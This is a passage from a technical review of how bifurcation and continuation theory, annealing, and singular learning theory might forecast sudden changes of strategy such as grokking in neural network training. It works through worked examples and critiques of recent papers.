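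Each representation is a set of clusters. Agmon describes a cluster by its weight, which is the share of the data it receives, and by the probability of each label within it. The derivatives of the logarithms of these numbers, collected in a vector u, satisfy

(I − D BA_β) u = ∂BA_β/∂β,

where I is the identity matrix and D BA_β is the matrix of derivatives of one update. The left-hand matrix becomes singular when an eigenvalue of D BA_β reaches 1, which is also the point at which critical slowing down is most severe.

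Annealing is continuation with the crudest predictor, since its first guess at each new β is the solution from the previous β. Agmon compared the methods on a task with an exact solution, in which the input is a fair coin flip and the label differs from it 30 per cent of the time. The error shrank roughly in proportion to the step size, both for annealing with one update per step and for steps along the path equation alone. When each path step was combined with one update, the error shrank almost in proportion to the square of the step size.

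The highest correlation between input and label in this task is 0.4, so the threshold from the previous section is β = 1/0.4² = 6.25. Agmon followed the solution down from β = 32. In the exact solution, the two clusters merge at 6.25, where an eigenvalue of D BA_β also reaches 1. With 20 or 100 steps, the numerical path overshot this point and merged the clusters too late. With 1,200 steps, it came so close to the point that the computed derivatives were about 100,000 times as large as at the start, and a special rule had to merge the two fastest-moving clusters.

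The resulting curve of compression against prediction still looked the same as the exact one, because a correct representation at the wrong β lies on the same curve. The method is good enough for computing the curve, but it was least accurate in β, which must be right to forecast the split.

The matrix of derivatives can be singular even where there is no bifurcation. In Agmon's example, F(x, y; β) = (x − β, 0), the matrix is singular everywhere because y has no effect, but the solution x = β changes smoothly and nothing splits. The information bottleneck has the same problem when a representation contains two identical clusters or a cluster with zero weight. Agmon removes this redundancy by merging identical clusters and deleting those with zero weight, and conjectures that the reduced matrix is singular only at bifurcations. The conjecture agrees with his numerical tests but has no proof.

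**Types of bifurcation.** In a continuous bifurcation, two clusters merge or one cluster's weight shrinks to zero as β falls. Agmon classifies both as pitchfork bifurcations. In a discontinuous bifurcation, the best solution switches from one solution to a separate one. For instance, when the input determines the label exactly, the best representation jumps at β = 1 from a single cluster to one cluster per label.

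Agmon's algorithm only lowers β because a new cluster can grow from zero weight as β rises, and nothing in the simpler solution's matrix shows beforehand where it will appear. Following the more complex solution as β falls is the only way to get a warning. Agmon finds this type of branch point more common in practice than merging. This matters for forecasting because a training run that acquires new structure goes in the direction that gives no warning.

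Too few coordinates can hide a bifurcation as well. In the example with the jump at β = 1, the eigenvalues of the single-cluster solution show the jump if the matrix has room for two clusters, but not if it has room for only one. Detecting the jump this way also depends on a special property of the information bottleneck. Any mixture of two optimal solutions at the same β is itself optimal, so a flat line always connects them. The tilted landscape lacks this property, because a ridge separates its two equally good valleys at h = 0.

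### Uses in machine learning

*Continuation Methods for Mixing Heterogeneous Sources* (Corduneanu and Jaakkola, 2013; first presented in 2002) describes an early application that searched explicitly for critical points. Corduneanu and Jaakkola trained a simple probabilistic text classifier on 10 labelled and 2,916 unlabelled newsgroup articles, with a control parameter λ that set the weight given to the unlabelled articles. They followed the solution from λ = 0 and stopped where the path turned back, because the model could change drastically beyond that point.

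Of 50 runs, 45 had a critical point, on average at λ = 0.93. In those runs, stopping at the critical point gave an error rate of 20.4 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for the standard method and 35.8 per cent for the labelled articles alone. Corduneanu and Jaakkola report that the critical point always marked a sudden change in performance, usually for the worse. However, the classifier used only 20 words, and the computation their method requires grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

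Later work on neural networks has mostly used continuation to reach a better solution. Chen and Hao (2019), in *A homotopy training algorithm for fully connected neural networks*, started with a small network and blended in a larger one by raising t from 0 to 1 in the output (1 − t) × small + t × large. When they applied this to the final layers of VGG13, an image-recognition network, its error on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 5.82 to 5.14 per cent. Their proof that the path exists covers only convex problems, which have no separate valleys, and they set aside the harder case with bifurcations. They followed one solution without searching for others, and in some tests they raised t in steps of 0.5, which is too coarse to locate a branch point.

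In *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods*, Pathak and Paffenroth (2025) used pseudo-arclength steps for *curriculum learning*, in which training moves from easier to harder versions of a task. In one version, λ gradually turned a linear network into a nonlinear one, and in another it changed the brightness of the images. To avoid computing the Hessian, they predicted each step from the previous two solutions and then trained with a penalty for leaving the plane perpendicular to that step.

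Pathak and Paffenroth tested small networks on handwritten digits reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. With the first curriculum, a one-layer classifier trained with pseudo-arclength steps reached 83.4 per cent accuracy, against 81.4 per cent for continuation in λ alone and 78 per cent for ordinary training. With the brightness curriculum, pseudo-arclength steps gave 77.2 per cent, worse than both alternatives. They beat ordinary training in four of five comparisons. Pathak and Paffenroth state that the method can track several paths after a bifurcation, but they followed only one in the experiments and report no folds or branch points along it.

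*Physics-informed neural networks for high-dimensional solutions and snaking bifurcations in nonlinear lattices* (2025) shows that pseudo-arclength steps can also pass turning points when the unknowns are network weights. However, the network represents the solution of a physical equation, and the branches are families of solutions to that equation rather than different ways of learning a task.

A smooth path from an easy problem may not lead to the best solution of the hard one. Silva and White (2024), in *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?*, give an example in which a continuous value between 0 and 1 gradually becomes a yes-or-no choice. The correct answer is 0, but the slope leads towards 1 from every value above 0.4, so the usual starting value of 0.5 gives the wrong answer at any learning rate.

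### Singular Hessians in ordinary training

The false detections in the information bottleneck are a much larger problem in neural networks. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab and should multiply it by 1 has the loss (ab − 1)²/2. Multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous curve. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The second eigenvalue is zero because the loss is constant along the curve, even though there is no bifurcation. The implicit function theorem doesn't apply because the solution is not isolated.

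Larger networks have far more of these directions. If a network with a million weights exactly fits 10,000 single-number targets under squared error, at most 10,000 eigenvalues can be non-zero, so at least 990,000 are zero at every such solution. A test that reports a branch point whenever any eigenvalue is zero would therefore report one at every such solution.

Penalising large weights is a partial remedy. Adding μ(a² + b²)/2 to the loss of the two-weight network, with μ below 0.5, leaves two isolated solutions, related by changing the sign of both weights. The previously flat direction now has curvature 2μ. This is only 0.02 when μ = 0.01, so an alarm must still distinguish a harmless small eigenvalue from one about to cross zero. The penalty also leaves some redundancies in place, such as rotations of internal coordinates that don't change the size of the weights.

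Removing every flat direction would remove too much. When the network fits its training data exactly, moving along a flat direction barely changes its training outputs but may change its answers to new inputs. Memorising and computing differ in this way, so the change of strategy may run along directions in which the training loss is flat. Agmon's reduction removes only coordinates that have no effect on the solution. A comparable reduction for a network would require checking its outputs on held-out inputs too.

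Redundancy also limits deflation. Reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function, and a layer of 100 units has 100! orderings. After one solution is deflated, Newton's method may only find a reordered copy of it. Farrell and colleagues recommend deflating all symmetric copies too, which is impractical for so many. They leave infinite families of solutions, such as the curve in the two-weight network, to future work.

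### The cost of finding eigenvalues

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, and computing all its eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Iterative methods avoid storing the matrix because they need only its product with a chosen direction v. This product is approximately the difference between the gradients at weights w + εv and w, divided by a small ε. By repeating such products, the *Lanczos method* can estimate the largest and most negative eigenvalues of networks whose full Hessian is too big to compute.

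These estimates are better at confirming a loss of stability than at forecasting it. A positive eigenvalue approaching zero is hard to pick out among thousands of others near zero. Once it is clearly negative, it lies at the edge of the range of eigenvalues, where iterative methods work well. If researchers already know the direction of the coming change, for example from networks trained earlier, they can measure the curvature along it with a single Hessian-vector product. Both measurements are noisier when computed on small batches of data.

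### Training time is not a control parameter

Even with exact eigenvalues, the path equation would describe how a solution moves when the problem changes, whereas in ordinary training gradient descent moves weights that are not yet at a solution. Agmon draws the same distinction for the information bottleneck, between following a solution as β changes and descending towards one at fixed β.

Under gradient descent, the weights stay close to the solution that continuation follows if the problem changes slowly enough. With learning rate η, gradient descent needs about 1/(ηκ) steps to make up most of its lag in a direction with curvature κ. For η = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, this is 1,000 steps, and the control parameter must change very little in that time. Because of critical slowing down, the weights fall furthest behind near a branch point, which is where the theory would be most useful.

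If the data, loss function and regularisation stay fixed, the loss landscape doesn't change. A sudden drop in the loss may then mean only that the weights have left a saddle that was there from the start. Bifurcation theory can describe such a run only if some other quantity changes slowly enough during training to act as a control parameter.

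## What plays the part of temperature in neural network training?

Annealing and continuation both follow a solution while a control parameter slowly changes. In neural network training, three quantities could be that parameter. Regularisation strength sets the size of a penalty on large weights, so changing it reshapes the loss landscape. Gradient noise randomly perturbs the network's weights, much as heat jostles molecules, without changing the landscape. The amount of training data determines how much a small difference in loss matters when two solutions are compared.

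In most runs the regularisation strength stays constant. The noise often falls, because engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. The amount of data grows if the network keeps receiving new examples, but in the standard grokking experiments the network trains on a fixed set.

### Regularisation and depth

The usual penalty, called *L2 regularisation* or *weight decay*, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a strength β. If β is large enough, the best solution has all weights at zero, and the network ignores its input. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves that how a network leaves this state depends on its number of hidden layers. The proof is for *deep linear networks*, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. There is no transition in a network with no hidden layer. The transition is continuous with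 one hidden layer and discontinuous with two or more.

A chain of layers that all share a single weight w shows why. With D hidden layers the chain multiplies its input by w^(D+1). If it should multiply by η, the loss is

½(w^(D+1) − η)² + (β/2)w².

- **No hidden layer.** The best weight is η/(1 + β), which changes smoothly with β.
- **One hidden layer.** The curvature at w = 0 is β − 2η. It changes sign at β = 2η, and two solutions at ±√(η − β/2) grow out of zero, as in the first landscape of the first section.
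- **Two hidden layers.** Close to zero, learning lowers the loss by ηw³, while the penalty raises it in proportion to w². The penalty is larger when w is small, so zero is a local minimum for every β above zero, and the network has to jump.

In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, the transition occurred at a penalty strength of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two. Nonlinear networks of the same depths behaved similarly. However, Ziyin and Ueda define the order of a transition by the lowest-loss solution, which training may not find.

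Ziyin and Ueda also started networks near zero and trained them with added noise. Networks with hidden layers drifted at random for a long time before they learned anything. With two hidden layers, the loss rose slightly and then fell steeply, as expected if the network had to cross a barrier. They suggest penalising the weights raised to the power D + 2 instead of 2. Near zero, this penalty is smaller than the gain from learning, so the barrier disappears.

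### A discontinuous transition worked through

For two hidden layers, let m = w³ be the strength with which the network has learned one feature of the data. The loss becomes

½(m − η)² + (β/2)m^(2/3).

Here m is the order parameter and η is the feature's strength in the data, which is 0.8 in this example. Setting the slope to zero gives

β = 3(η − m)m^(1/3).

The right-hand side peaks at about 1.05, when m = η/4 = 0.2. The equation has no non-zero solutions for β above this peak and two for β below it. The larger solution is a minimum, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between that minimum and the one at m = 0. The two minima have equal loss at β ≈ 0.88, where the non-zero minimum is at m = η/2 = 0.4.

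| β | Non-zero minimum | Its loss (0.32 at m = 0) | Barrier height from m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.022 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.033 |
| 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.040 |

If β rises slowly from zero without noise, the network keeps the feature until β reaches 1.05, even though m = 0 has the lower loss once β passes 0.88. If β then falls, the network never regains the feature at any positive β. With noise, it can cross the barrier back to the feature once the barrier is low enough. For small β, the barrier's height is roughly proportional to β³.

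The curvature gives a warning only as β rises. The curvature at the non-zero minimum, measured in m, then falls from 1 at β = 0 to 0.67 at β = 0.88 and zero at β = 1.05. As β falls, the curvature at zero, measured in w, equals β and does not change abruptly at β = 0.88. Agmon found the same asymmetry in the information bottleneck.

### Following a trained network with Pathfinder

Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, looked for such jumps in image classifiers with a procedure they call *Pathfinder*. It starts with a network trained at β = 0, raises β by a small step, trains from the current weights until the error stops improving, and repeats. At each step it minimises

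E(w) + β|w − w_ref|²,

where E is the error without a penalty and w_ref is a chosen reference point, usually zero. Like annealing, this is continuation with the crudest predictor, and ordinary training is the corrector.

They applied it to networks with two hidden layers of 128 units that classified the MNIST digits. As β rose, the error made five large jumps and some smaller ones. At each large jump, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more particular digits. Three networks with different weights at β = 0 gave indistinguishable curves, with the jumps at the same distances from zero. A learning rate ten times as high left the jumps in place.

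For a fixed dataset and architecture, the thresholds seem reproducible across runs, which any forecast would need. But the sweep finds where a trained network loses a digit, and in the worked example, a network that starts without the feature gains it at a much lower β, if at all. Ersoy and colleagues leave open how the path traced by the penalty relates to the path of ordinary training.

Ersoy and colleagues' evidence from curvature is incomplete. The penalty adds 2β to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of E, so the penalised loss becomes flat in some direction when the smallest eigenvalue of that Hessian reaches −2β. They placed w_ref near the fourth jump and tracked the Hessian's fifty largest eigenvalues. The fiftieth fell below zero as the network approached the jump, while the largest stayed positive. The error surface therefore curves downwards in some directions there, as their explanation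 requires, but the penalised loss may still curve upwards in those directions. A direct test would compare the smallest eigenvalue with −2β.

Pathfinder can also use one trained network as the reference point for another. When Ersoy and colleagues did this, a β of around one millionth was enough to draw the networks together, and the error stayed almost constant as they moved closer. The separate solutions found at β = 0 were therefore not isolated valleys, although they may still have worked differently.

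### Gradient noise as temperature

The variance of gradient noise is inversely proportional to the batch size B, the number of examples in each batch. With learning rate ε, one step adds random movement with a variance proportional to ε²/B. Moving a given distance downhill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so the variance accumulated on the way is proportional to ε/B. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) therefore treats the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature.

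They varied this ratio and the spread of the starting weights in networks with two hidden layers and found three regimes. In one, the network learned well. In another, fluctuations were too strong for learning. In the third, large starting weights pushed the units into ranges where their response was almost flat, so the gradients nearly vanished and the network hardly learned.

Rose's temperature is part of the function that deterministic annealing minimises. Gradient noise has a comparable effect only if the network has time to settle into a statistical equilibrium. In that case, if the noise has the same strength T in every direction, the probability of finding the network at given weights is proportional to exp(−loss/T). Breadth then raises a valley's total probability because a broader valley contains more weight settings. For example, suppose one valley's minimum loss is 0.01 lower than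 another's, but it is twice as sharply curved in each of 100 directions. The network spends more time in the broader valley once T exceeds 0.01/(50 log 2), or about 0.0003.

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it almost disappears when the network fits every training example, because each example's gradient is then close to zero. A network that has memorised its data therefore has a lower effective temperature than we would estimate from its learning rate and batch size. Park and colleagues also point out that a network in training is not in equilibrium, since its weights move steadily away from their random starting values.

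### Escape from a trapped state

If a barrier of height ΔE separates two minima, noise of temperature T eventually carries the system across. In the standard theory of such escapes, the logarithm of the average waiting time is a constant plus ΔE/T, so a small change in temperature can change the waiting time greatly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that this waiting time causes grokking's long delay.

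They used a deep linear network with two hidden layers, 170 weights and two features to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap it, they trained it at β = 0.361, just above the 0.36 at which it lost the weaker feature, and then lowered β to 0.32. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Networks that started without the weaker feature took about 5,500 epochs, and those that started with neither feature took more than 10,000, in two stages.

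Ersoy and Wiesner then measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the average escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the batch size was always 64, so the experiment tested only the dependence on learning rate.

Other numbers fit the explanation less well. In the one-mode loss, the two minima have equal loss when β is 84 per cent of the threshold at which the non-zero minimum vanishes, whatever the value of η. With a threshold of 0.36, the losses are equal at about β = 0.30. The trapped state would then have the lower penalised loss at β = 0.32, but Ersoy and Wiesner describe the state with both features as the global minimum.

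The slope of their line also implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, well above the highest value of 0.04 in the worked example. They attribute the excess to the many other directions in weight space. But in their formula, the correction for these directions adds a constant to the log escape time, so it cannot change the slope. The sensitivity to learning rate has better support than their explanation of the barrier.

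Another experiment came closer to ordinary grokking. The network started without the weaker feature and trained on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. A linear network cannot memorise these noisy examples, so the delayed improvement occurred without a memorising strategy.

These results show that a network can stay trapped for thousands of epochs and then change abruptly. Networks that grok in ordinary training may not be trapped in the same way, since the randomly initialised networks in the same experiment learned quickly.

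### Explanations of grokking without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, argue that no barrier exists. The molecules of a rapidly cooled liquid can get stuck in a disordered arrangement, called a glass, which then slowly changes towards a more stable state. In their analogy, the fast fall in training loss is the rapid cooling, memorisation is the glass, and generalisation is the slow change that follows.

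They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 67 from half of all possible examples. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they estimated the *entropy*, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce that combination. Their sampling method pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited, so it also reaches rare ones. If an entropy barrier separated memorising from generalising, networks of intermediate test accuracy would occupy less volume than either memorising or generalising networks. They found no such dip in volume on the two tasks that showed grokking. At low training loss, generalising networks occupied by far the largest volume, and the test accuracy of the most common kind of network changed continuously with the loss.

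Training with AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent with weight decay, stayed far from this equilibrium during the plateau. When Zhang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights at 30, most of the delay disappeared and training stayed close to equilibrium. They also built an optimiser that explores more widely. The network trained with it generalised after about 2,000 steps without a long plateau, although its weights grew to an overall size of about 175. The network can therefore generalise on this task without its weights shrinking.

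The entropy map combines all networks with the same loss and accuracy, so a large volume of intermediate networks doesn't guarantee an easy path from the particular memorising network that training has reached. Zhang and colleagues also studied different networks and data from Rubin and colleagues, who found two competing minima, so both accounts could be right about their own cases. A follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), notes that AdamW runs stay in the low-entropy region for a long time even though the transition is accessible and statistically favoured. A forecast would need the speed of the relaxation, which the map doesn't provide.

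A long delay may occur without a barrier or noise. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyse noiseless descent with a small weight decay μ. The network first moves quickly to a connected set of solutions where the slope of the training loss is zero. After a time of order 1/μ, it drifts along that set towards smaller weights.

The two-weight network from the previous section behaves this way. With the loss (ab − 1)²/2 + μ(a² + b²)/2, the difference a² − b² halves every (log 2)/(2μ) units of time. If μ and the learning rate are both 0.01, this takes about 3,500 steps, during which the product ab, and therefore the network's output, hardly changes. In a larger network, such a drift could change the outputs on new inputs while the training outputs stay the same.

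Experiments could distinguish these explanations. If the delay comes from noiseless drift, doubling μ should roughly halve it, and changing the batch size should have no effect. If it comes from escape over a barrier, it should grow exponentially with batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner kept the batch size fixed, so their experiment doesn't show how the delay depends on it.

### Data as a control parameter

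Researchers can also vary the amount of training data between runs. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on modular addition with different fractions of all possible sums. Their order parameter compares the variance in the five main directions of the network's internal representations with the variance in the rest. It is large when a few directions dominate, as in networks that have learned the circular structure of the task.

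A true phase transition should become sharper as the system grows, so the experiment was repeated for many values of the modulus p, with 50 random seeds per setting. The change became steeper as p increased. The curves of a statistic that compares the spread of results across seeds crossed near the same training fraction, about 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in a denser set with larger p. The way fluctuations between seeds grew with p fitted a transition better than a smooth change.

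It is still unclear whether the transition is continuous. At the two largest values of p, one statistic suggested a jump, but the results did not form the two separate clusters expected from a jump. Bi and colleagues measured the networks late in training, so the boundary does not show when the change happens within a run.

The amount of data and the weight decay penalty can also interact. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* (1999) analyzed a network with a single unit. As the rescaled amount of data rises, a second solution with small weights and low error appears at 12 and becomes the better one at about 15. The transition disappears if the rescaled weight decay is at least 0.006, so a stronger penalty can replace a jump with a gradual change.

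### Free energy in singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the preferred solution changes with the number of training examples, n. It applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights instead of choosing one setting. After n examples, the probability of weights w is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−nL(w)),

where φ is the *prior*, the distribution before any data, and L is the average loss per example. This distribution is the *posterior*. It has the same form as exp(−L/T) with T = 1/n, so adding data is like cooling.

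With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, φ acts as a weight penalty whose strength relative to L is also proportional to 1/n. More data therefore reduces both the temperature and the regularisation in Bayesian learning, whereas engineers choose the amount of data, the temperature and the regularisation separately in ordinary training.

The free energy of the region around a solution is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight it contains, before normalisation. For large n it is approximately

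F = nL + λ log n.

Here λ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of the solution's complexity. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount δ of the minimum is roughly proportional to δ^λ. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. The two-weight network without a penalty has one curved and one flat direction, so λ is ½ instead of 1. At the moment of a continuous split, when the landscape is x⁴/4, λ is ¼. The coefficient is therefore meaningful even at solutions where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and the tests of continuation theory do not work.

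Suppose that a simple solution has loss 0.010 and coefficient 5, and a complex one has loss 0.008 and coefficient 20. Their free energies are equal when

0.002n = 15 log n,

which happens near n = 85,000. With 10,000 examples the simple solution has the lower free energy, 146 against 264. With 200,000 the complex one does, 1,844 against 2,061. The change is abrupt, because the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it over about 5,000 examples. Neither solution has to become unstable, so the curvature at either one need not give any warning.

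The predicted switch point is sensitive to the formula's inputs. If the complex solution's coefficient is 22 instead of 20, the switch moves to about 98,000 examples. The formula also omits smaller terms, which can matter when n is modest.

To estimate λ in a network, researchers add noise to the weights while pulling them back towards the solution, and measure the average rise in loss. At noise temperature T, this rise is about λT. The estimate requires only gradients, so it is feasible for networks whose full Hessian is too large to compute. However, it depends on the settings of the sampling procedure.

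### Bayesian transitions and training transitions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the theory with training on a task small enough to analyse. The network compresses six input features into two numbers, then reconstructs the features. Many of its solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5.

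The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. The formula successfully forecast a change between two distinct solutions, though the researchers had to know both solutions beforehand.

Gradient descent behaved differently. Its loss curves plateaued at the same family of solutions, and the estimated coefficient rose each time the loss dropped. However, Chen and colleagues never observed a jump from the pentagon to the hexagon during training, even with training sets of 1,000 examples. They suggest that a high barrier may separate the two, or that the jump is improbable at each step.

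They therefore propose a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior as n grows, but some transitions in the posterior never happen in training. Their analysis supported it for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two. If the hypothesis is right, we can use the theory to list possible changes of strategy, but not to tell which of them a run will make.

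### A general strategy that gives way to memorising

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between loss and complexity in transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden rule from a fixed set of M rules, and the network had to predict the next output. The network could memorise the set and work out which rule applied, or use *ridge regression*, a general method that also works for new rules. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

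When M was small, the networks went straight to memorising. For M between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their error on new rules fell and then rose. For M of 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

The free energy formula gives a possible reason. Ridge regression is the simpler solution when M is large, so it can have the advantage until the lower loss of memorising outweighs its extra complexity. A smaller loss gap delays the switch. In the numerical example above, reducing the gap from 0.002 to 0.0002 moves the switch from 85,000 examples to about a million.

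Carroll and colleagues' estimates partly agree with this. The coefficient of the memorising networks rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began to appear, but it stopped rising above M = 32, though they had expected it to keep rising. The Bayesian theory also implies that memorising should eventually win for any finite M, but the networks with large M never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues mention limited network capacity, insufficient training and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible reasons.

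In these experiments, M was a better-understood control parameter than training time. It had a measurable threshold, and the chosen value of M favoured one strategy over the other.

### Does a posterior describe a training run?

Near a minimum, gradient descent with a constant learning rate can approximate sampling from a posterior, with the gradient noise setting the temperature. Free energy is therefore relevant to training, but only if the network has time to explore the competing solutions. The absence of a jump to the hexagon and AdamW's distance from equilibrium suggest that networks often don't have enough time.

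Training time also cannot simply replace n. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, make this point about grokking, in which the dataset stays the same throughout. Both memorising and generalising have almost zero training loss. Their difference in free energy is therefore about

(λ_memorising − λ_generalising) log n,

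and it doesn't change as training continues. If generalising has the lower coefficient, it is the preferred solution from the first step, and the length of the delay depends entirely on how training moves. Grokking also runs in the opposite direction to the transitions that Chen and Carroll studied, since complexity falls while the loss hardly changes.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out sums increased. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues changed in a similar way until the end of grokking, then rose while the coefficient kept falling. The coefficient therefore added little information beyond ordinary curvature during grokking.

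Their formulas do not independently confirm that generalising is simpler. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for memorising and a typical value of about 81,000 for generalising. These are not directly comparable, because the memorising figure is calculated with the first layer's weights frozen. The evidence for a fall in complexity therefore comes from the measured curves.

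Cullen and colleagues regard the theoretical connection between the posterior and gradient descent as unfinished. Even if we could always determine which solution has the lower free energy, we would not know when the network will change from one to the other. Predicting the time requires measurements from the training run itself, such as a threshold computed from the network's current representations.

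## Can a critical point be tracked while the network is still learning?

Rose's threshold for the first split depends only on the covariance of the data, and researchers can compute the covariance of a network's internal representations at any training step. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) computes this covariance throughout training, updating the threshold as the network learns. Yang proposes that comparing the threshold with the current state of a small clustering model shows when the network first acquires usable structure.

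### A clustering probe on a moving representation

Yang attaches the clustering model, or *probe*, at one point inside the network. The part of the network before that point, the *encoder*, turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*. The probe is a Gaussian mixture, which models the representations as coming from several equally likely clusters, each with its own centre. All the clusters have variance 1/β in every direction, so a high *precision* β means narrow clusters. During training, the probe adjusts its centres and β to make the observed representations as probable as possible.

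The probe shares representations among the centres by the same formula as deterministic annealing, so the same threshold applies. The collapsed probe, with all its centres at the mean, becomes unstable when β exceeds

β_c(t) = 1/λ_max(t),

where λ_max(t) is the largest eigenvalue of the representations' covariance at step t. Yang tracks the ratio β(t)/β_c(t), which equals β(t)λ_max(t) and passes 1 at the threshold. The ratio can rise because the probe's clusters get narrower or because the encoder spreads its representations out. Computing it requires no labels.

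The experimenter sets only the starting value of β, usually about 0.08, and the probe then learns it during training, whereas Rose's temperature stays under the experimenter's control. The probe, which usually has ten centres, sends no gradient back to the encoder, so the network trains exactly as it would without the probe.

### Why the ratio crosses one

Yang proves that β and β_c must cross at some finite time if β eventually stays above some constant, β_c eventually stays below the same constant, and β_c does not increase on average late in training. The proof also requires β to start below β_c, which is why its starting value is low. Since β − β_c is continuous, starts negative and ends positive, it must pass through zero.

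The first two hypotheses already imply that β ends above β_c, so the theorem adds little to them, and it doesn't predict when β crosses β_c. The proof doesn't use the third hypothesis, which some of Yang's image experiments appear to violate.

Crossing the threshold is hard to avoid. Suppose the representations have d dimensions and an average variance of v per dimension. While all centres are at the mean, the probe minimises dβv/2 − (d/2) log β, so the best precision is β = 1/v. Unless the variance is the same in every direction, the largest variance λ_max is above the average, and the threshold 1/λ_max is therefore below 1/v. For a fixed representation, a β that starts below the threshold and rises towards 1/v will then cross it, whether or not the representations form clusters.

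Yang's tests on artificial data show the same limitation. With a single round cluster, the centres still separated, but the gap was about 27 times smaller than with two real groups at the same ratio, and its direction varied randomly between seeds. A ratio above 1 means that the probe can improve its fit by splitting, which can happen even when the data contain no distinct groups.

### The crossing in modular addition

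To study grokking, Yang trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, using the whole training set at every step. The standard setting used modulus 97, 30 per cent of all sums as training data and a weight decay of 1.0. The table gives average training steps over three seeds.

| Setting | Training data fitted | Ratio crosses 1 | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 253 | 37 | 8,900 |
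| Modulus 113 | 297 | 39 | 6,633 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 263 | 36 | 38,150 |
| Half of all sums | 242 | 54 | 1,250 |
| No weight decay | 273 | 36 | None within 50,000 |

Yang divides a run into three stages: the crossing, a long plateau and an escape. On this reading, generalisation becomes possible at about step 37, but the network then stays near a saddle for thousands of steps until weight decay moves it away.

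The crossing does not distinguish runs that generalise from those that don't. All 15 runs crossed between steps 34 and 60, before they had fitted the training data. The networks trained on half of all sums crossed last but generalised first. The networks trained without weight decay crossed at the usual time and ended with the highest ratio, about 430 compared with 90 in the standard setting, but never generalised. The weaker claim about eligibility is also untested, because showing that crossing is necessary would require runs that fail to cross.

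The step at which the crossing occurs also depends on the probe. Yang varied the number of centres from 2 to 50 in one seed, and the crossing stayed at step 40. Yang did not vary the starting value or learning rate of β. Judging by how fast β rose in that seed, it was roughly 0.12 at the crossing. A probe that started β at 0.15 would have crossed earlier or begun above the threshold, with no change in the network. The number of centres does affect the ratio later in training. At step 10,000, the ratio was 32 with two centres and 102 with fifty.

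Yang uses a second measure, *NC1*, to tell the plateau from the escape. It compares how much representations vary within each class with how much they vary between classes. In modular addition, the classes are the correct answers. When the network generalised, NC1 fell by about four orders of magnitude in a few hundred steps, while the ratio changed by less than a factor of three. Computing NC1 requires the correct answers, so an observer without them would have had little sign that the network was generalising.

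### Instability and visible change

Yang explains the plateau by the slow growth of a split near its threshold. If ε is the separation between the centres, Yang's model is

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise,

where α is a positive constant. As in the two-point example of the section on annealing, growth is slow just above the threshold, so the separation takes time to become visible.

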